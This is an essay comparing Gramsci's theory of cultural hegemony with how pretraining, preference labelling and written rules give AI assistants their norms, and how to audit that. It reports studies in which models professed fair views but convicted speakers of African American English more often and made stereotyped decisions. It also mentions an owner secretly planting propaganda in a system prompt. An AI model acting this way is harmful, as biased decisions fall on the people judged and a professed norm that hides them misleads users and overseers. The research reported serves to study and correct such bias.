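# Gramsci's cultural hegemony as a model of how training data gives AI assistants their norms, and how to audit it

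## What the comparison says, and how an assistant is trained

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) was an Italian journalist and communist politician best known for the idea of cultural hegemony, in which one group leads a society mainly through the consent of the others, with force in reserve. He argued that people consent because the leading group's view of the world has become everyone's common sense, which they pick up at school, in church and from newspapers. Since about 2021 several writers have said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeat this process. The models learn from enormous amounts of text and then from judgements about which answers are good. These writers argue that the assistant picks up the norms of whoever wrote most of the text and made most of the judgements, and that those norms then look like neutral advice in its answers.

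Suppose a woman of thirty asks an assistant how to tell her parents that she won't be moving home to look after them. The assistant drafts a kind message and advises her to be clear about her limits, not to apologise for having a life of her own, and to offer to help find a carer. This advice assumes that an adult's independence comes first, without presenting that as one position among several. A norm assumed in this way is an unmarked norm. Many readers would see only tact in the advice, but in a family where caring for one's parents is a clear duty, whether her independence comes first is the main question.

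*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that refuses to gender the wording of an email because its training forbids it, and so imposes other people's values on the user. Because the refusal is open, that user can at least see the rule and object to it, which the daughter cannot do.

### Gramsci's question

Gramsci grew up in Sardinia, a poor region, and went to Turin in 1911 to study linguistics at the university. He left the university in 1915 to write for the socialist press. When workers occupied factories in Turin in 1919 and 1920, Gramsci thought their factory councils could grow into a new kind of state, as the soviets seemed to be doing in Russia, but the occupations were defeated. In October 1922 the king invited Benito Mussolini to lead a government, and by 1926 Mussolini was turning it into a dictatorship. The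 police arrested Gramsci, by then a member of parliament and head of the Communist Party, on 8 November that year. The prosecutor said, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, that "we must stop this brain from functioning for twenty years", and the tribunal sentenced him to slightly longer.

Gramsci spent his prison sentence trying to explain his own defeat: why revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar unrest in Italy had ended in fascism. Many Marxists expected economic crisis to bring down the old order by itself, but in Western Europe it had not. Shortly before his arrest, Gramsci had written that the ruling class in advanced capitalist countries had "political and organizational reserves" that Russia's had lacked. In his prison notebooks, he located those reserves in civil society. Russia's civil society was "primordial and gelatinous", so whoever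 captured the state captured nearly everything. In the West, a "sturdy structure of civil society", made up of schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, surrounded the state and could survive even when the government was unstable. He used two terms from the First World War to describe the strategies this implied. A war of manoeuvre is a direct assault on the state, while a war of position is the slow process of gaining influence inside those other institutions. The historian Perry Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, calls the passages on East and West the most celebrated in the notebooks.

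This explains why Gramsci, a communist leader in a fascist prison, wrote so much about priests, schoolteachers and serial novels. He thought culture was where his side had lost. These topics also looked harmless, which mattered because the prison authorities read what he wrote.

Gramsci's prison notebooks run to about three thousand pages, and he did not write them for publication. Quentin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith, who edited and translated *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971), describe plans he dropped because he was ill or could not get the books. When he recopied earlier notes after 1933, he became still more cautious and removed even Marx's name. Postwar editors arranged the material according to a programme of essays he had sketched in 1932. Anyone comparing his ideas with a language model is therefore working from notes, some of them in tension with one another, rather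 than a finished theory, and two writers who both cite Gramsci may have different notes in mind.

### From web text to assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, which *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines as a system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. Developers first assemble a corpus, the text the model will learn from, much of it collected by automated crawls of the public web. They then filter out duplicates, spam and pages they judge offensive or worthless. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI's engineers built a classifier that kept pages resembling those Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues point out that nobody measured what else the classifier discarded.

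The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and very large when *p* is near 0. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Ethan Zuckerman (2025) gives the example of "the car drove down the", which is more likely to be followed by "road" than by "sofa". The model learns from the text that cars drive on roads, without anyone programming it in, and it learns the idea that grown daughters have lives of their own in the same way.

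*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that next-token prediction is itself biased, because it favours probable continuations and smooths over unusual ones. That conclusion seems hasty, since a model that predicts well gives rare continuations the low probability they should have. Much of the loss of variety comes later, when the software that generates text picks mainly from the most likely tokens, or when further training narrows the range of answers.

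After pretraining, a model continues text but is poor at answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore use the same method of prediction to fine-tune it on example answers from hired writers or other models. Human judgement enters directly here, because someone writes down what a good reply to the worried daughter looks like.

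Developers next collect preference labels. The model produces two or more answers to one request, and a person or another AI system marks the better one. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) all the leading laboratories use it. The reward model stands in for human approval and reflects the labelers' tastes. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that if the labelers like confident, fluent answers, the assistant will learn to sound confident and fluent whether or not it is right.

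Developers also write rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also produces preference labels by judging which answer fits the principles better. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. Through these documents, a few people make many of the judgements about how models should behave. The documents are also the easiest place in the process for an outsider to look up a norm.

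The last stage is deployment, when the company that runs the assistant puts a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the user types. In Zuckerman's example, a request for a red velvet cake recipe may reach the model along with hundreds of other instructions. The company can change the system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

So people's judgements enter at every stage, but the people involved change. In pretraining, no one grades the individual predictions, but people wrote the text and other people chose it. Web authors mostly didn't know their writing would be used for training. Labellers follow instructions, and the developer's staff usually write those instructions and the rules. A claim that training passes on the dominant group's norms is incomplete unless it specifies which of these people belong to that group.

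### Who has made the comparison

Bender and colleagues put the word "hegemonic" into wide use in this field. They argued that a corpus can be huge without being diverse. Access to the internet is uneven, harassment drives some people off the large sites, crawlers tend to miss blogs that few others link to, and filters then remove more text. At each step, they wrote, people likely to hold "a hegemonic viewpoint" are also more likely to have their words kept. They also described value-lock, in which a model keeps reproducing the usage of the year its developers gathered the text, while social movements change how people speak. These arguments concern whose words end up in the corpus. Hegemony in Gramsci's sense also requires people outside the leading group to come to accept its view as their own.

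Researchers who measure cultural bias took up Gramsci's vocabulary over the next few years. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023), a study of cultural dominance in language models, cites scholarship on Gramsci, and *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) cites Gramsci directly. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) found that models tend to associate general common sense with a few dominant cultures, though it uses "common sense" to mean practical background knowledge, which is not what Gramsci meant. AlgorithmWatch's *Cultural Hegemony* (2023), a magazine glossary entry, gives the everyday example of the way people smile in AI-generated pictures, a Western habit that the software adds without being prompted to.

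Others looked beyond the corpus to alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) mentions Gramsci, treats models as bearers of a "dominant ideology", and argues that aligning a model in one political direction can shift notions that have no obvious link to it. A later revision discusses emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas. *The problem of alignment*, by Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, similarly describes alignment as a set of mechanisms "to impose a normative model of morality".

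Zuckerman, who teaches at the University of Massachusetts, gave one of the fullest versions of the comparison in a lecture at the University of Copenhagen. (His notes are dated 19 November 2025, but the Center for Philosophy of AI's *Past events* page lists 2 December.) He begins with Gramsci's claim that capitalism lasts because schools, newspapers and churches make it seem natural, so anyone who wants to change it must first change the culture. He then says that training compresses a civilisation's writing into "an opaque pile of linear algebra", and that the relationships between words that make a model useful also carry the writers' assumptions. A model asked for a sentence about a woman is three to six times as likely to give her a stereotypically female job as a stereotypically male one, though no one programmed it to.

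Zuckerman also argues that these assumptions are hard to remove, even for an owner who wants them gone, and cites Elon Musk's trouble with the chatbot Grok as evidence. He says the assumptions belong to people who are WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. He cites a study in which models answered the World Values Survey, a questionnaire given in many countries, much as WEIRD people do. He counts himself among those responsible, because one widely used web corpus contains some 400,000 tokens from his blog.

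People who have written less online fare worse. Zuckerman puts the number of Indonesian speakers at about 200 million, yet Indonesian still counts as a language with few digital resources. Models seldom indicate such a gap and instead fill it with something plausible. When a Kashmiri colleague asks ChatGPT for the opening of a story, the ones set in London or Paris are good, while those set in Srinagar contain generic details of a poor country that would convince an American but no Kashmiri. Because models' output also enters later corpora, Zuckerman expects the pattern to harden, which is the nightmare of his title. Gramsci thought hegemony was fragile because the leading group must keep renewing it, and Zuckerman fears that AI will renew it automatically. As a remedy, he proposes models that language communities build from text and speech they choose.

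The early steps of this argument rest on measurements, and the last ones are forecasts. A step in the middle also uses one of Gramsci's terms loosely. Zuckerman calls the people whose writing the models are trained on a "historic bloc". Gramsci used the term for an alliance of classes and other social forces under one leadership, and it isn't clear that bloggers, Wikipedia editors and Reddit users lead anyone.

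The people who make the comparison also disagree about what the dominant norms are. Bender and colleagues wrote that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in English web text. Zuckerman finds a broadly liberal outlook in the finished assistants, closer to his own than to Musk's. Both could be right, because the earlier paper dealt with corpora and pretrained models, before ChatGPT existed, while Zuckerman was describing products that had been through every later stage of training. If so, those later stages can override the corpus to some degree, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistants simply pass on whatever is most common on the web.

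Some writers doubt that Gramsci is the right guide. The Digital Orientalist's *Artificial Intelligence Hegemony* (2026) accepts the resemblance but notes that AI systems operate by "automated patterning rather than conscious ideological leadership", and leadership was the core of Gramsci's idea. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) instead uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault to interpret Constitutional AI as government through care, in which training forms a model that would not want to misbehave. Hegemony in Gramsci's sense would have to form the users rather than the model.

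Two questions remain. The first is whether each of Gramsci's concepts has a counterpart in the making and use of an assistant, and whether that counterpart serves the same function. The second is how to test this. The advice to the daughter might come from how often such advice appears in English text, from labellers who liked its tone, or from a company rule about respecting users' choices. She might take it as obvious, or laugh and ring her mother. Only some combinations of these causes and reactions would count as hegemony, and the assistant's answer would read the same in all of them.

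## Hegemony: leadership by consent, and the conditions it requires

Gramsci inherited the word "hegemony" with two meanings. Russian Marxists used it for the working class's leadership of its allies in a coalition. Nineteenth-century Italian writers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used it for winning a newly unified nation over to its state, so that the state would not have to rely on force alone. Gramsci combined the two meanings: he thought a class could come to rule a whole society much as a party leads its allies.

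### Leading and dominating

Gramsci's clearest statement comes in a note on the Risorgimento, the nineteenth-century unification of Italy. He wrote that a group's supremacy takes two forms, "domination" and "intellectual and moral leadership". The group dominates its opponents, with armed force if need be, and leads the groups that are close to it. It must lead before it wins power and keep leading afterwards. His example was Cavour's party, the Moderates, and its rival, the Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi. The Action Party had its own programme and heroes but no firm base in any class, and whenever it wavered, the outcome suited the Moderates. King Victor Emmanuel II supposedly said that he had the Action Party "in his pocket". Neither party led the peasants, because neither would offer them land reform.

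Gramsci widened the idea of the state to include civil society. In one note he wrote "State = political society + civil society", which he explained as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". Political society means the government, courts, police and army. Civil society cannot impose legal penalties, but it still changes people's customs, morals and ways of thinking. People now tend to use "civil society" for charities and pressure groups that speak up to those in power. Workers' Liberty's *Gramsci glossary* (2018) points out that in Gramsci's sense influence runs the other way, and consent trickles down. He wrote that a state asks for consent but also "educates" it through private associations. He wondered, "do the readers of a newspaper form an organisation, or not?", and one could ask the same about the users of a chatbot.

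In *The Intellectuals*, an essay from the notebooks first published in 1949, Gramsci gave the job of educating to intellectuals, whom he defined by their function in society. Everyone thinks, but only some people have the job of organising what others think. A new class brings its own "organic" intellectuals. A factory owner, for example, needs engineers, economists and lawyers, who turn what suits the factory into general principles. The new class also finds existing "traditional" intellectuals, such as priests and philosophers, who regard themselves as heirs to a long and independent line. Gramsci remarked that the philosopher Benedetto Croce felt close to Plato and Aristotle but did not hide his links with Agnelli, the head of FIAT. A group on its way to power tries to win traditional intellectuals over.

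The AI company staff who write a model's rules look like organic intellectuals of their industry, while the scholars and encyclopaedia editors whose writing goes into the training data look more like traditional ones. The assistant itself belongs to no class and is probably better compared to a newspaper or a school than to an intellectual.

To lead an alliance of this size, which Gramsci called a historic bloc, a group must make concessions. At what he called the economic-corporate level, tradesmen support only other tradesmen, and manufacturers only other manufacturers. A group begins to lead when it can present its own growth as everyone's, on a "universal" plane, and when it gives up some immediate gains to keep its allies. But these sacrifices "cannot touch the essential", by which he meant the group's decisive role in the economy. Bismarck's pensions for German workers fit this description,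 since they left the factories with their owners. Gramsci also thought compromise was practical, because a leader can use force against enemies but not against people whose goodwill and enthusiasm he needs.

### Six conditions

Gramsci never listed the conditions for hegemony, but these passages imply six. Hegemony comes in degrees, so a condition may be only partly met. If one is missing entirely, another term will usually fit better.

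1. A group leads. Its members share a position or an interest, and other people follow their direction. People who merely have something in common, such as everyone who posts in English, do not yet make up a group in this sense.
2. Institutions spread its outlook. To Gramsci's civil society, the comparison with AI adds web platforms, labelling firms, AI companies and the assistants themselves.
3. People take its norms for granted. The norms have entered common sense, where, as Acaroglu (2022) puts it in *Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937)*, they settle into quasi-natural "facts" that guide daily practice. In an assistant's answers, the counterpart is the unmarked norm.
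4. People outside the group consent. Gramsci allowed for passive as well as active consent, and he traced it to the prestige that a leading group enjoys because of its place in production. Obedience out of fear does not count, and silence can hide disagreement, as the political scientist James Scott argued.
5. The group makes concessions to them. The Nation's *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye* puts this strongly: leadership by consent can never occur without some concession to the led.
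6. The group gains, in that other people's consent helps it keep its position.

The last condition is easy to abuse, because somebody profits from almost anything. Gramsci mocked Marxists who respond to every event by asking only "who profits directly". He first asked what a movement's followers wanted and which of their real needs its demands met, and only then considered the suspicion that someone was using them.

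### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that training is hegemonic has a premise for each condition.

| Premise | Condition it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One group wrote, chose or judged most of what the assistant learns from, and this group leads others in society. | A leading group | Web authors, labellers and rule-writers have different interests and follow no common lead. |
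| Training carries the group's norms into the assistant, which passes them on to outsiders. | Institutions | The norm turns up just as often in a model trained without the group's text or labels. |
| The assistant relies on the norms without presenting them as one position among several. | Norms taken for granted | The assistant mentions the alternatives without being asked. |
| Users outside the group come to accept the norms, and nobody forces them to. | Consent | Users ignore the advice, or follow it only because an employer insists. |
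| They accept them partly because the group has given up something to win them over. | Concessions | Outsiders' complaints never change the product. |
| Their acceptance helps the group keep its position. | Advantage | The group would do equally well if users rejected the norms. |

If all six premises hold, training helps the group maintain its hegemony. Bender et al. and Zuckerman argue mostly for the first three, which concern text, training and output. The fourth needs evidence about users.

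The argument works only if "the group" is the same group in every row, so web authors can't fill the first row and AI companies the last. Suppose the assistant that assumed the woman's independence came before caring for her parents got this assumption from English-language text and from labellers who liked it. The company that runs the assistant earns the same whether or not she moves home. The assistant will write a more dutiful message if she asks, but this costs the company almost nothing, so it is hardly a sacrifice. Employers who want workers free to move might gain from the norm. If so, they would be the leading group, and someone would have to show how their leadership influenced the text or the labels. It is also possible that nobody in particular gains, in which case the advice reflects a widespread norm without serving anyone's hegemony.

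### Majority opinion, bias, propaganda and censorship

Writers on AI often use "hegemonic" where a plainer word, such as "majority", would do. A majority can hold an opinion without leading anyone, and the leading classes Gramsci wrote about were minorities. He contrasted organised consent with the "generic and vague" consent that people express at the moment of an election. A survey in which most people agree with an assistant's advice measures something like this vague consent and doesn't show how they came to agree.

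Statistical bias is a systematic gap between what a model produces and some target, such as the real share of nurses who are men. Unlike hegemony, it requires neither leadership nor consent. A model that reproduced a country's opinions in exactly the right proportions would have no bias by that measure, but it would still reproduce any hegemony that existed there. A developer could therefore correct every measurable bias and leave the hegemony in place.

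Propaganda is a deliberate effort to persuade people for a cause. A leading group may well use it, but most of the people who pass on a society's common sense, such as village schoolteachers, believe it themselves and aren't campaigning for anything. Gramsci complained that some Marxists treated politics as an endless series of conjuring tricks and reduced criticism to exposing swindles. An investigator who looks only for a hidden manipulator behind an assistant's answers makes the same mistake.

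Censorship is a form of domination because it removes alternatives. People may keep disagreeing in private for decades. Under hegemony, the alternatives stay legal and in print, but most people find them odd or impractical.

### Four cases

A corpus mostly in English is the weakest candidate of the four. English speakers include Nigerian nurses, Indian civil servants and union organisers in Ohio, who follow no single leader. A high proportion of English means that people writing in English had more opportunity to shape the model than people writing in other languages. Gramsci did write that an ideology born in a highly developed country spreads to less developed ones and affects the balance of forces there. To apply this to a corpus, a researcher would have to name the group whose outlook the English text expresses and then find people elsewhere who had adopted it.

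Agreement that the Earth is old resembles hegemony much more closely, but an audit should not count it as hegemony. Schools teach it, nearly everyone accepts it without having checked, and an assistant will give the figure of about 4.5 billion years without mentioning other views. It seems to involve institutions, consent and norms taken for granted, if a factual belief counts as a norm. But geologists make no concessions to win people over, and their position hardly depends on what the public believes about the Earth's age. The belief also rests on measurements of radioactive decay, which would come out the same whoever held power. Auditors need a firmer distinction between fact and hegemony than Gramsci's, or they will count every uncontroversial fact as hegemony. He sometimes wrote as if mass acceptance were the real test of whether a way of thinking is rational, although the Stanford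 Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that he reduced truth to agreement.

Suppose the owner of an assistant adds a line to its system prompt telling it to speak well of a tax cut he wants. He stands to gain and has the means, but he lacks consent. The line is a command to software, which he can delete in a minute, and if he keeps it secret, its effect on users is propaganda. It could still contribute to hegemony later if enough users came to see his view of taxes as simple prudence, but that would take time and other institutions.

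The hardest case is newspaper text scripted by a state. A ministry sends every paper the same article, the papers print it, and a crawler collects the copies for a corpus. Gramsci described something close to this when he wrote that the dictatorships of his day abolished the independence of parties, unions and cultural associations and tried to incorporate them into the state. In such a country it is hard to tell whether readers consent or just have nothing else to read, and many will recognise an official phrase and discount it. But a model that has learned the phrase may repeat it in its usual tone, without the newspaper's name, to someone abroad who has no reason to be suspicious. Training would then have turned recognisable propaganda into an unmarked norm. This satisfies the third condition in a way the newspaper did not, though the reader abroad may still not believe the phrase.

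### Where force and consent belong

Gramsci's notes are inconsistent about where force and consent are located, a weakness in the definition that Perry Anderson attacked in 1976. In *The Intellectuals*, Gramsci put hegemony in civil society and direct domination in the state. Elsewhere he defined the state as a sum that includes civil society, so the state contains both hegemony and domination. In a note against free-trade economists, he wrote that "civil society and State are one and the same", because even a free market depends on laws and the force to uphold them. His translators add that he usually used "hegemony" for leadership alone but sometimes for leadership and domination together.

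Anderson set out to test whether the notes formed a coherent whole. He blamed much of their disorder on borrowed vocabulary and the prison censor, but he still regarded the contradictions as real. He wrote in a later preface that he had aimed to show the "oscillations and contradictions" in Gramsci's most original themes, and the reasons for them. The dispute mattered in practice because the Communist parties of Italy, France and Spain, which claimed Gramsci as an ancestor, were close to entering government. If consent in civil society was all that protected the existing order, they could hope to change it by persuasion, without ever confronting the state's force.

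Peter Thomas replied in *The Gramscian Moment* (2009) that leadership and domination are "strategically differentiated forms of a unitary political power" (quoted in a Workers' Liberty review, 2019), rather than rival accounts of power. A class wins its allies' consent partly because it can dominate the alliance's opponents. Allies are more willing to follow a leader who can protect them and deliver results.

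These readings lead an investigator of AI to look for different things. If consent belongs to civil society and force to the state, a private company's assistant operates only through consent, and the investigator overlooks government pressure on the company. If state and civil society are the same thing, a ministry's script is hard to distinguish from a company's style guide. Gramsci's sum is the most useful reading because it keeps force and consent distinct and requires the investigator to account for both.

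Thomas's reading also requires naming the people whom the leading group dominates, which comparisons with AI seldom do. Possible examples are labellers, who may lose the work if they ignore the instructions, and users, who may lose their accounts if they break the rules. These sanctions are mild compared with the police and the army, and it seems a stretch to call them domination. If there is no stronger example, an assistant is at most one instrument within a hegemony whose coercion comes from elsewhere.

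### Whether a class has to lead

Gramsci insisted that hegemony "must also be economic". Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe dropped this requirement in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their version of hegemony as a process of "discursive articulation", in which scattered groups and demands combine into one collective identity. No economic class has to be at the centre, and several hegemonies can exist side by side.

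Their version makes the first premise much easier to defend, because the leading group no longer has to be the owners of industry. It could be a loose alliance of engineers, policy staff and educated users who share an idea of what a good answer looks like. But this version also removes the fixed interest on which the sixth condition depends. Gramsci could say in advance what a ruling class needed to protect, whereas an alliance that exists only through its shared language has no such interest. A determined critic could then find hegemony behind any common opinion. An auditor can reasonably drop the class requirement, but should then specify, before looking at any answers, which group is supposed to lead and what it stands to gain.

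Researchers have also applied the empty signifier, an idea from Laclau's later work, directly to AI. An empty signifier is a word that rallies people because it has no fixed meaning, so rival groups can each try to give it their own. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" works in a similar way. Nearly everyone favours AI aligned with human values, but researchers variously take this to mean aligned with people's wants, intentions, stated preferences, idealised preferences or norms of communication, and some take it to mean avoiding catastrophe.

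Such a word can stay empty only until a developer collects data to train a model. Kirk and colleagues identify two decisions the developer must then make. The first is whether to use a broad target, such as "which answer is better?", or named traits such as honesty. The second is who defines the target. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer sets one meaning in detailed guidelines and counts disagreement among labellers as error. A descriptive approach lets labellers apply their own understanding and treats their disagreement as information. Published work often mixes the two. For example, one team that trained a model to summarise text asked people which summary was best, and then told them at length what makes a summary good.

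The parallel with Gramsci is close in one respect. A leading group puts its own aims on a "universal" plane, and the phrase "human values" also sounds universal. Kirk and colleagues show where to find the point at which one group's meaning of such a term replaces everyone else's. In one Google project, for example, the labelling guidelines defined "safety" by objectives the team had derived from the company's own AI principles. Kirk and colleagues do not show that anyone keeps the term vague in order to rule, and they propose only that developers state their choices openly.

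## Common sense, good sense and contradictory consciousness

Gramsci would say that a norm people take for granted has entered their common sense. His term, *senso comune*, means the beliefs that people around you hold without having examined them, whereas the English phrase suggests practical wisdom. *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* (Gramsci, 1932), an essay from the eleventh prison notebook, starts from the claim that everyone is a philosopher. Nobody can speak without relying on some picture of the world, because the language already contains one, and people absorb more of it from religion, sayings and folklore. They usually pick this picture up from their village, the parish priest or an old man whose word is law, rather than choosing it.

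The outlook people absorb uncritically is inconsistent. Gramsci wrote that it contains "elements of the cave-man" next to principles of modern science, along with local prejudices from every past phase of history. Common sense is therefore a product of history and differs between periods and places. Argument does little to make it consistent. Gramsci describes a man who loses a debate to someone cleverer but keeps his opinion because he remembers that somebody once convinced him of it, although he can no longer repeat the reasons.

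Gramsci called the sound core of common sense "good sense". His example is the popular advice to take things philosophically. This partly means putting up with one's lot, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he saw such resignation as the danger of common sense. But it also means thinking before acting on impulse, which he thought worth developing. A critic can therefore start from something people already believe.

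The parents of the woman who won't move home may believe that a daughter should look after them. There is good sense in this, since old people need care and paid carers are expensive, but that doesn't show that the carer should be a daughter rather than a son. The assistant's advice that she be clear about her limits is a similar mixture. People who care for others without a break do wear out, but it doesn't follow that her independence comes first.

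### The missing inventory

In the essay's best-known passage, Gramsci says that history has left "an infinity of traces" in each person without leaving an inventory of them, so criticism has to begin by compiling one. To do this, a person would work out where each belief came from and what problem it was meant to solve, since a belief that suited a remote past may be useless now.

He doubted that anyone could do this for a whole society. He wrote that a history of common sense was "impossible to write because of the lack of documentary material". Peasants left few records of what they found obvious, so historians had to rely mainly on the history of philosophy, which covers the thoughts of an educated minority.

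Searchable corpora remove part of this obstacle. The web contains many posts and replies, many of them dated, in which people ask strangers whether they are wrong to refuse a parent something. A researcher could count how often the replies recommend "setting boundaries" each year and find which sites used the phrase first. Researchers can also measure whose writing the corpora include. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

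But many people still leave no record, and what people wrote in a corpus may differ from what they did. Counts can also mislead, since some of the web's African American English is parody that mocks its speakers, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The deepest common sense may be the hardest to find, because people rarely write down what everyone around them already assumes.

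### How far a pretrained model fits the description

A pretrained model resembles Gramsci's uncritical person in two ways. It holds incompatible outlooks, so it can continue a sermon in the preacher's terms and an atheist's blog in the blogger's. It also has no record of where those outlooks came from, because pretraining adjusts the same internal numbers for every document without tracking which document changed what. An inventory of sources is in one respect more feasible for a model than for a person, because the developer could keep every document the model learned from, whereas nobody can recover everything a person has heard.

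The main objection is that a model has no practical life. Gramsci's worker learns things at work that contradict what he has learned to say. A model has no class, wages or workmates, and in pretraining only another text can contradict a text. Models can now also learn from the results of their own choices, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that they form new biases this way, so not every bias need come from the corpus. This is closer to experience, but the model still has no livelihood that depends on the outcome and no one in the same position to unite with.

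Good sense survives only in a weak form in AI assistants. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT paired words with men's and women's names in a stereotyped way, then immediately pointed out the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. But when Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, it largely missed the biases in them. The model has the material for criticism, presumably because people have written so much about bias, but a user has to ask for it in the right way. Gramsci thought people's good sense came from dealing with the world, whereas the model's comes from what others wrote.

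"Common sense" fairly describes what a model takes from its corpus, as long as the term means a jumble of beliefs whose origins are lost. Gramsci also hoped that the people who hold these beliefs would find reasons in their own lives to revise them, and that hope doesn't apply to a model.

### Words and deeds

Gramsci thought that an ordinary worker has two views of the world, "or one contradictory consciousness". One is implicit in what he does and unites him with the people he works with. The other is verbal, and he has inherited it from the past uncritically. For example, a worker might say that people get what they deserve and then go on strike for a sacked colleague. The verbal view still ties him to a social group and influences his conduct. The conflict between the two views can leave him unable to decide anything.

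Gramsci argued that a subordinate group's words and actions conflict because it borrows its words from another group. It believes those words in normal times, and its own outlook shows only occasionally, when its members act together. He thought hypocrisy might explain such a conflict in individuals, but not in large masses of people.

Applied to an AI assistant, contradictory consciousness becomes the testable claim that the assistant states one norm when asked and follows another when making decisions. Gramsci's worker voices old, borrowed beliefs, while his actions contain something new. In an assistant, the order is probably reversed. Its stated norms often come from late in training, through preference labels and the developer's rules, while the norms in its decisions may be left over from the corpus. If so, there is no reason to expect the norm it acts on to be the healthier one.

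### Dialect and stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of such a gap. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and a second set of tweets that were not translations of each other. The prompts never mentioned race. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the model's probability for adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The adjectives came from surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933, so the models could be compared with people of different decades.

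The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When prompts asked openly about African Americans, the answers were mostly favourable and most resembled those people gave in 2012, though the match was seldom better than chance. When prompts indicated race only through the use of African American English, the answers most resembled those people gave in the 1930s and were even less favourable. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

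Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the openly stated adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the score for the adjectives prompted by dialect stayed close to −1.1. The two models probably differed in other ways, so human feedback may not be the whole cause, but the pattern is consistent with a model acquiring a new avowed norm while keeping an older one. Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the result.

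Gramsci had some of this prejudice himself. He grew up with Sardinian, yet he wrote in the same notebook that someone who speaks only a dialect has a more or less provincial and "fossilized" view of the world.

Bai and colleagues found a similar gap for other stereotypes. GPT-4 did well on existing tests of open bias, including one where it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of questions that gave too little information to answer. The researchers then gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant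 ones to "black".

Pairing words is not much of a decision, and a model that must choose between two names may guess from frequency. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked for decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. For GPT-4, each extra point of word bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, the model did both tasks in the same prompt, and the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. For example, it said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for dialect.

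These models are now old, and newer ones can reason at length before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on fifteen of the stereotypes. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, and GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative overtones of the word "cause". In some models, reasoning seems to bring answers into line with an avowed norm about stereotypes rather than weaken learned associations in general.

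### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in general terms with their choices in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that these choices were hypothetical. A model told that it controls a runaway trolley has no reason to believe it, so its answer is still a stated preference.

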